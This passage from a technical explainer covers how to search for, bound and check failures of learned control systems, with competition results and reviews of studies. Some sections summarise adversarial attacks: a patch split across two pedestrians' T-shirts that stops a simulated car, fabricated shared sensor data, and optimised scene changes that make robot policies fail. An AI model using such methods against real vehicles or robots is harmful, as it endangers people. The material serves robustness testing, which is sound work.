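The most common evolutionary method is CMA-ES. It draws a batch of disturbances from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Bayesian optimisation uses the runs so far to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried disturbance and how uncertain that prediction is. It next simulates a disturbance whose predicted score is bad for the system or very uncertain. The fitting takes longer as runs accumulate, so the method is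 useful mainly when each simulation is slow.

Gradient-based search is the most efficient option when there are thousands of variables, such as the pixels of a patch. But a simulator contains collisions, gear changes and detections that appear or disappear, and gradients carry no information about these events. Over long runs, gradients can also become too large or too small to help the search.

Scores can be flat even when the requirement has a margin. One requirement in the competition described below states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds. To violate it, the car has to reach 50 while the engine stays under its limit. The margin is the larger of the engine's excess over 3,000 and 50 minus the car's top speed. If the engine peaks at 3,200, the margin is 200 whether the car's top speed is 45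 or 49, even though 49 is closer to a violation. The tool ForeSee avoids this by scoring one part of the requirement at a time. It uses a tree search to choose the part and CMA-ES to optimise its score.

### Results of the 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of an annual contest between falsification tools. Eight tools took part, each with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The models include an automatic transmission, five cars following one another, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. None of the tools differentiates through the simulator, so the contest provides no evidence about gradients.

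The table compares uniform sampling with four of the tools. It shows the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the reported mean number of simulations. The tools could vary the throttle and brake only in fixed time segments.

| Requirement | Uniform sampling | ForeSee (CMA-ES) | ConBO-LS (Bayesian) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
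| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 7 (52) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| Fourth gear held for 2.5 seconds after a change | 10 (48) | 10 (40) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| Speed below 50 if the engine stays below 3,000 | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Regular periods with a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars | 0 | 8 (523) | 1 (1,387) | 8 (44) | no result |

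Uniform sampling is a surprisingly strong baseline. With this input format, it found a failure in every one of ten trials on 15 of the 29 requirements, so a new method's success on those is little evidence that it improves on uniform sampling. The first and last rows are more informative because uniform sampling never found a failure there.

CRLFal performed best overall among these tools. It chooses the input for each time segment after observing the system's response to earlier inputs, and it learns from a score for how much each part of the run contributes to a violation. It used at most 100 simulations per trial.

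GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 for inputs and gives it the margins of earlier attempts. In the first row, it succeeded on the first simulation in every trial, presumably with full throttle and no braking. The prompts use the original signal names, so GPT-5 can apply general information about cars, and this widely published benchmark may also have been in its training data. On the fourth-gear requirement, where common sense helps less, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as uniform sampling. Directing a search towards the right inputs isn't always enough either. For the first requirement, another tool, ATheNA, was given a score that explicitly rewards high throttle and low braking, and it still failed in all ten trials.

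The comparison is unfair to ConBO-LS, which had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. Its means also seem to include unsuccessful trials, since the mean and median of a single success would be equal, but the reported values are 1,387 and 1,500. Some teams tuned their tools for each requirement, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner.

A failed search does not prove that a system is robust, as the steam condenser shows. In 2026, no tool found an input that violated the condenser's pressure limits. But *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that a tool called FReaK found one in all ten trials, using an average of 45 simulations. FReaK fits a simpler model to past runs and searches that model for failures. It did not enter in 2026, so anyone who saw only that year's results might have thought the condenser was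 robust.

### Searching for the most likely failure

The smallest disturbance that causes a failure may almost never occur. An analyst who has a probability model of the disturbances can look for the most likely failure instead. For the small car with independent gusts, the problem becomes

$$\max_d\ \sum_k \log p(d(k)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x(k+1)=0.5\,x(k)+d(k),\quad x(0)=0,\quad x(3)\ge 1$$

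Suppose that at each step there is a 90% chance of calm, an 8% chance of a moderate gust of 0.6, and a 2% chance of a strong gust of 1. Under the peak measure, the smallest failure is three moderate gusts, which bring the car to 1.05. Its probability is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. Two calm steps followed by one strong gust bring the car to exactly 1, with a probability of 0.9² × 0.02, or about 1.6%. This failure has a higher peak but is about 32 times as likely.

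The total probability of failure is 2.2%, so preventing only the smallest failure would remove about a fortieth of the risk. If the gusts instead followed normal distributions with a mean of zero and equal spread, the failure with the smallest Euclidean size would be the most likely, because the log-probability falls in proportion to the sum of the squared gusts.

Adaptive stress testing solves this problem with reinforcement learning. A learning program chooses the disturbance at each step, and its reward is the log-probability of that disturbance. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. The program therefore learns to cause failures first and then to find more likely ones. Like any falsification method, it can get stuck in a local optimum, and the failure it returns may not be the most likely one.

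This objective suits weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers, where data can supply the probabilities, but not attackers, who may choose a disturbance because it is rare and nobody has prepared for it.

### What random samples can guarantee

Random samples can support a guarantee about how often large deviations occur. Suppose an analyst draws $N$ disturbances independently, simulates them all and records the largest deviation. Let $q$ be the deviation that 1% of disturbances exceed. The recorded maximum is below $q$ only if every sample misses that 1%, which has a probability of at most

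$$(1-0.01)^N$$

After 1,375 independent random samples, the analyst can say that at most 1% of disturbances cause a deviation larger than the recorded maximum, with a chance of just under one in a million of being wrong. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of variables.

But the statement applies only to the distribution the analyst sampled from, and it doesn't bound the worst case. With gusts drawn uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, there is an 88% chance that 1,375 samples contain no failure of the small car. The claim that at most 1% of gusts cause a failure would then be true, but an adversary could still cause a failure. Runs from a falsification search can't serve as the samples, because each proposal depends on earlier results.

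#### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation extends this idea to problems with several unknowns. The analyst samples disturbances, finds the best solution that satisfies the requirement for all of them, and bounds the probability that this solution will violate the requirement under a new disturbance. One example is the sampling method of Ait Si and colleagues for nonlinear systems, where the unknowns are the disturbance limit and the controller settings. They scale each sampled pattern of disturbances with the limit, so the samples remain valid when the solver changes the limit.

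The samples must be independent, and the guarantee weakens as the number of unknowns grows. For a convex problem, the standard bound requires 1,661 samples with two unknowns, compared with 1,375 with one. Ait Si and colleagues solve a non-convex problem, which needs a different bound. Their largest run, with 500 samples, is too small for one-in-a-million confidence at the 1% level even with a single unknown.

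#### Gaussian-process bounds

Bayesian optimisation can produce a bound on the worst case itself, but only under a strong assumption about smoothness. Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021) seek an upper bound on the maximum of an unknown function $J$, such as the deviation, in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*. After each simulation, the Gaussian process gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ for every disturbance $z$. With a chosen probability, the true value $J(z)$ lies within $\beta\sigma(z)$ of $\mu(z)$ for all $z$ simultaneously.

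The next simulation uses the disturbance $z$ with the highest $\mu(z)+\beta\sigma(z)$. No value of $J$ can exceed this number, and $J(z)$ is at least $\mu(z)-\beta\sigma(z)$, so the true maximum is at most $J(z)+2\beta\sigma(z)$. The search stops when $2\beta\sigma(z)$ is below a tolerance $\alpha$. It then returns the measured value of $J(z)$ plus $\alpha$ and an allowance for noise.

The factor $\beta$ depends on an upper limit on a norm of $J$ that measures how sharply $J$ can vary. The analyst has to supply this limit and can't confirm it from samples, because a narrow spike may lie between them. If the limit is too low, the search stops early and the bound may be wrong. For the usual kernels, a function with a jump has no finite norm, so the guarantee doesn't cover a tracker that switches abruptly between cars.

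A result from the competition shows that bounds from Gaussian processes can be wrong. The tool Part-X divides the disturbances into regions, fits a Gaussian process in each, and estimates what share of all disturbances causes a failure. For a requirement that the car hold second gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it, the upper 95% confidence limit on that share was 0. Yet Part-X found failures in all ten trials, and uniform sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that the true share is about 1%. The limit may be wrong because gear changes make the margin jump.

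#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no smoothness. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to predict failures while a system is running. A neural network predicts the rest of the path, and the score of a run is the predicted margin minus the actual one. The analyst computes this score for $k$ calibration runs and sorts the results. For an allowed error rate $\delta$, the limit $C$ is the score at position

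$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

in ascending order. The score of a new run is at most $C$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, $C$ is the 95th score. If $C$ is 0.3 and the predicted margin is 0.5, the monitor can report a margin of at least 0.2.

The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a monitor calibrated in dry weather has no guarantee in snow or under attack. The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If a fifth of all runs take place at night, a monitor that is always right by day and right 75% of the time at night is still right in 95% of runs overall.

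For an error rate of 1%, 99 calibration runs are enough, far fewer than the 1,375 above, because this rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. The chance of drawing a set for which more than 1% of new runs exceed the limit can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 1,375 runs, that chance is at most one in a million.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

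Recent experiments show where attacks that fool a perception network stop working in the complete system. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a simulated car with T-shirts bearing a picture of a red flower. They optimised the picture so that YOLOv5, a common object detector, would recognise it as a stop sign, using the detector's gradients and 1,213 training images from the driving simulator CARLA. They then tested the picture against a different system, the driving agent Transfuser++.

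When the picture replaced the face of a real stop sign, the car stopped. When one pedestrian wore it on a T-shirt, it biased the perception network towards seeing a stop sign, but the car didn't stop in any of ten runs because the shirt was too small. Two pedestrians therefore each carried half of the picture, lining up so that the halves joined in the camera's view. The car didn't stop when they stood still, but it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs when they walked along at about its speed and stayed in view.

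With so few runs, the zeros are weak evidence of safety. An attack that works 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all ten runs. The researchers also optimised only the picture and designed the pedestrians' movements by hand. A search over the pedestrians' positions and speeds, with the whole car in the loop, might find a more reliable attack.

False data can also get past the perception stage and fail at a later one. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share sensor data, where an attacker sends the others false information. In one CARLA run, the victim's software perceived a car and predicted that it would cut in. But the predicted position was far enough ahead that the planner didn't treat it as an obstacle, and the victim kept driving at 23.2 km/h. In another run, the attacker tried to make a blocking car appear outside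 the lane, but altered only every other frame, so the car reappeared in its true position in the frames between. Other runs ended in unnecessary braking or a collision. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often each stage stops an attack.

Such closed-loop experiments are still uncommon. *AD²* (2026) describes research on attacks against end-to-end driving systems in a closed loop as very limited.

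### Attacks on robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It has no separate perception stage, so the comparison is between a changed movement and a failed task. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out that a changed movement doesn't always make the task fail, because a robot can often complete a task in several ways. Their search therefore rewards changes in the robot's movements, which provide a graded signal to guide it, and adds a much larger reward if the task fails.

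They use CMA-ES to vary one aspect of the scene at a time: the rotation of an object, the position and strength of a light, or the position of a picture on the table. With ten samples in each of 50 rounds, a search takes 500 evaluations. They tested four models on simulated household tasks. The table shows the average failure rates for two of them:

| Model | Change | Unaltered scene | Random change | Optimised change |
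|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Object rotation | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| π0.5 | Lighting | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Picture on the table | 4% | 12% | 46% |
| OpenVLA | Object rotation | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| OpenVLA | Lighting | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA | Picture on the table | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |

A badly placed picture on the table makes π0.5 fail almost half the time, but testing only random changes would make it look fairly robust to such pictures. The scenes that cause failures are quite specific. In one group of tasks, the optimised rotations caused failures in 98% of runs. When Liu and colleagues made the distribution of rotations ten times as wide, the rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. Training π0.5 on the scenes they found reduced its failure rate under optimised rotations from 86% to 57%, while the rate in unaltered scenes rose from 4% to 5%.

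The rotation results probably overstate the models' weakness. The search allows any orientation, including objects upside down or on their side, and some of these may make the task impossible for any robot. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem by excluding scenes in which the model always fails. The model sometimes succeeds in the remaining scenes, so its failures there aren't simply due to an impossible task. The method also uses CMA-ES, but rewards a scene for causing more failures than earlier scenes that produced similar internal activity in the model. It therefore finds varied failures instead of many versions of the same one.

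## Checking a reported result

Someone who must accept or reject a claim of robustness often has only the published result and perhaps some software. The first check below needs only the published numbers, and the last needs new data from the system.

### Both bounds and the gap between them

A reader needs both a certified lower bound on the minimum failure cost and the lowest cost of any known failure, because whether the system can fail within a budget between the two is undecided. If the problem maximises the deviation instead, a simulated failure gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation and a proof gives an upper bound.

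A single number from an attack, such as the tracker's 6.81, is a sign that a result fails this check. So is a statement that many runs produced no failure.

Results that cover many starting states need both bounds too. On the colour braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and left 1,825 undecided, so the share of completely safe cells is between 46.8% and 65.0%. On the greyscale version, where no cells are undecided, the share is 65.4%.

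### Replaying the failures

Anyone who reports a failure should publish the perturbation that caused it, so that others can run it on the complete system. The check fails if the perturbation is missing or if the complete system still meets the requirement when the perturbation is applied. A failure found in a simplified model, such as the one caused by the smallest attack on the tracker, may not occur in the complete system.

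Rounding a number for print can remove a failure. The small car fails if $x(3)$ is at least 1, and the weakest constant gust that causes this is 4/7. If the gust is printed as 0.571, replaying it gives an $x(3)$ of only 0.99925. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can also produce a false failure. The 64-bit number closest to 4/7 is slightly too small, so the exact value of $x(3)$ is about $6\times10^{-17}$ below 1, but the computer rounds the last sum up to 1 and reports a failure. When the margin is this small, the replay needs higher precision or exact fractions.

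Tolerances cause a similar problem. The neural network verification competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the problem's constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this enlarges the set of inputs, which may then contain a failure that the original set doesn't. For example, no gusts within a budget of 0.571 make the car fail, but a referee who allows an extra 0.001 would accept gusts of 0.5715 as a counterexample. Two tools could then both score, one by proving robustness and the other by refuting it.

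Since 2026 the organisers have allowed no tolerance on the input. They recompute the network's output from the submitted input, using a fixed version of one program. If that output misses the failure condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the program used for checking also rounds, so the result in a borderline case can still depend on the software. A failure that appears only with a tolerance is best treated as undecided.

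### Testing the verifier

A program that implements a correct verification method can still produce false proofs, for example because of rounding. Suppose the car must satisfy $x(3) \le 1$ and the budget is the 32-bit number closest to 4/7, which is slightly above 4/7. The worst-case position is then about $1 + 4.5\times10^{-8}$, which violates the requirement. Step-by-step 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so a verifier that relies on it would report a proof. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down prevents this, but makes the bounds slightly looser.

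Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and make the final comparisons in 64-bit. They record discrepancies between the two precisions, but explicitly don't claim that their results are sound against rounding errors inside the software library that computes the bounds. The margins are worth publishing along with the verdicts, because such errors could change the verdict for a cell that passes by a millionth of a metre, but probably not for one that passes by several centimetres.

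Programming errors can be much larger. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set involving vision transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers couldn't expose a mistake. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

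One benchmark tests verifiers on problems with known answers. Its developers train each network to misclassify certain chosen inputs and to resist ordinary attacks everywhere else. They also limit how confidently the network misclassifies the chosen inputs, because a large margin would make these inputs easier for an attack to find. They then discard every planted counterexample that a stronger attack finds. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any claimed proof for one of these problems is false. The benchmark exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which went on to win the 2026 competition.

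Zhou and colleagues mix the planted problems with ordinary ones so that developers can't tell which are which. The set in the 2025 competition lacks this protection because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in it has a counterexample. A developer could pass it by making the tool more cautious on those networks, so a clean result there is weaker evidence. The competition also discourages false proofs by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer, equal to the points for 15 correct answers. The penalty applies only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

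An analyst can run the same kind of test on their own problem by running the verifier on a claim already known to be false. If the tracker has a confirmed failure at a cost of 6.81, the verifier must fail to prove robustness for a budget of 7. Akinwande and colleagues' procedure skips the proof step for every cell in which it has found a collision, so it never runs this test. Running the verifier on even a sample of the 3,464 falsified greyscale cells would show whether it wrongly proves any of them safe.

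Checking the result with a second verifier also helps, though less so if both verifiers depend on the same solver or library. Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach can't test most verifiers because it is tied to particular ones.

### Varying the tolerance, measure and horizon

A correct verdict can depend on a setting that the analyst chose almost arbitrarily. The table shows the small car with a peak budget of 0.55:

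| Setting | Minimum failure cost | Robust at 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, failure at 1 | 0.571 | yes |
| Four steps, failure at 1 | 0.533 | no |
| Three steps, failure at 0.95 | 0.543 | no |

A paper that gave only the first row would be correct, but one more step or a 5% stricter limit reverses the verdict. The paper should report where the verdict changes. If failure means reaching 1 at the last step, this car is robust for runs of any length whenever the budget is at most 0.5, which is more useful to know than the first row. The tracker's minimum failure cost, by contrast, stays the same over a wide range of tolerances.

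A limit on the Euclidean size of a change to an image has to be converted to give a limit per value. If an image has $n$ values and each may change by up to $r$, the Euclidean size of the whole change can be as large as $r\sqrt{n}$. The tracker's first network takes 1,764 values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 42. A guarantee for all changes with a Euclidean size of up to 4.2 therefore covers every change of up to 0.1 per value, but may not cover larger ones. It does not support a claim that every value can change by up to 4.2 at once.

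### Whether the model matches the system

A result can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the real system. The clearest warning sign is a guarantee reported without data from where the system will operate.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure the match and include it in the guarantee. Like Watson and colleagues, they count how often a perception system produces each reading. They then keep an interval for each probability instead of a single value:

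1. They divide the state space into tiles, place the system in each tile many times and record its readings. From the counts they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each reading. Every set of probabilities that fits within the intervals is a possible model of the system.
2. A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement across all these models. They call this probability $1-\beta$.
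3. They collect new runs in the environment where the system will operate. For each tile, they start by treating all possible probabilities as equally likely and update this belief with the new counts. They then draw random probabilities from the updated belief and record what share of the draws fits within the intervals from step 1. The median share over all tiles is the confidence $1-\gamma$ that the model is valid in the new environment.

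The intended guarantee has one probability inside another:

$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr(\text{a run in the new environment meets the requirement}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big] \ge 1-\gamma$$

Wider intervals raise the confidence that the model is valid, but they also admit worse models and so lower the guaranteed safety.

#### The waypoint and the mountain car

In the first test, a simulated agent must get within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It observes its own position exactly and the waypoint's position with noise. The model has 576 tiles with 200 readings each. From ten starting positions, the guaranteed probability of success ranges from 69% to 84%.

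Peper and colleagues then shifted the readings to imitate new environments. In four data sets without a shift, the agent always succeeded and the confidence in the model was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with shifts of 2.45 to 3 units, the success rate fell from 51% to 3%, and the confidence was 0 every time. The method therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because they excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45, which they couldn't classify conclusively. A gradual change in lighting or a slightly misaligned camera could well produce such a shift.

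The second test is MountainCar with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. From two starting states, the model checker guarantees a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps. In one of these states, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and at its top speed of 0.07 units per step, so the hard part of the task is over. The new runs for step 3 used the same image noise as the original ones, so this test doesn't show how well the method works in a new environment.

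#### Weak points in the guarantee

The tile size has a large effect on the waypoint result. With tiles 1 unit wide, the guaranteed probability of success is 3.6%. It rises to 69.5% with tiles of 0.75 and 99.98% with tiles of 0.5. These are all lower bounds, so the low values don't show that the agent is unsafe, but an engineer who required 90% would accept the system only with the smallest tiles. The figures of 69% to 84% for the ten starting positions also come from tiles of 0.5, and Peper and colleagues don't explain why they are lower than 99.98%.

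The confidence levels are also weaker than the theorems suggest. Step 1 divides the permitted error among the possible readings in a tile, but not among the tiles, so 95% confidence in each of the mountain-car model's 1,008 tiles doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole model. The published algorithm also computes intervals only for readings that occurred, but a misreading that never appears in 100 samples could still have a probability of up to 3.6% at the 95% confidence level.

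The median in step 3 has a similar weakness, because it describes a typical tile while the theorem needs the whole model to be valid. If ten tiles each had an independent 78% chance of fitting, the chance that all ten fit would be only about 8%. The published confidence is useful for detecting large changes in the environment, but it isn't the probability that the safety guarantee still holds.

### Whether failures in a learned world model are real

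Some world models also take a robot's actions as input, so an analyst can search them for failures without risking the robot. Akinwande and colleagues state that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, but the experiment they cite, from *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tests a different claim.

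Ward and colleagues trained a world model on successful runs in which a technician remotely steered a two-armed robot to handle cables in a data centre. When the robot does something unlike those runs, the model's predictions become less certain and a monitor raises an alarm. On 16 further recordings from real robots, the monitor correctly classified an average of 95% of the nine failures and 88% of the seven successful runs, across 32 ways of choosing the runs that set the alarm threshold. This is evidence that a world model can help detect real failures as they happen, although the sample is small. Ward and colleagues didn't search the world model for failures and then try to reproduce them on the robot.

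*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by running the same robot policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. Many of the failures generated by the world models had no counterpart in the reference environment. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, one world model showed the robot failing to grasp the can in 98% to 100% of runs, compared with 18% to 36% in the reference simulator.

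World models also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of nearby scenes in which a small change to an object's position, angle or size made a large difference to a policy's success rate in one of the simulators. The world models underestimated that difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. When one bottle was turned by a further 20 degrees, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Two world models showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change and four showed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran the world models only on the two scenes in each pair, so some of the models may show the failure at a slightly different angle.

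In 400 runs of two tasks on the real robot, they compared the kinds of failure and the stage at which each occurred, but not these boundaries. The frequencies in the world models differed from the real ones, and the most accurate model for one task was not the most accurate for the other. They didn't repeat the real runs to measure how much the frequencies vary by chance, as they had done in the simulators.

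A failure found in a world model is a possible failure of the robot, and someone still has to replay it on the real system. The evidence so far doesn't support treating the two as the same.

### What the standards cover

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. It covers only the network, so an assessor needs separate evidence about the filter, the controller and the model of the camera.

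SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been jointly developing ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. Following the process doesn't establish a particular failure cost or lower bound, so an applicant still has to supply those figures. A claim of compliance should name the exact draft or edition and state whether the relevant aviation authority accepts that version.

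### What a report must state

To repeat a check, another person needs:

- the system model, including the network's weights, the time step and the starting states
- the allowed perturbations, the measure of their size, and whether the budget applies to each step or to the whole run
- the exact definition of failure or recovery, with the tolerance, the horizon and the type of inequality
- both bounds and the method behind each, or the number of verified, falsified and unresolved cases
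- every reported failure as a full-precision input, with the random seeds and the software needed to replay it
- the verifier's version, solver, numerical precision and time limits, and its results on problems with known counterexamples
- the settings at which the verdict changes
- the source of the data behind the model, and the environment in which someone tested the model against the real system
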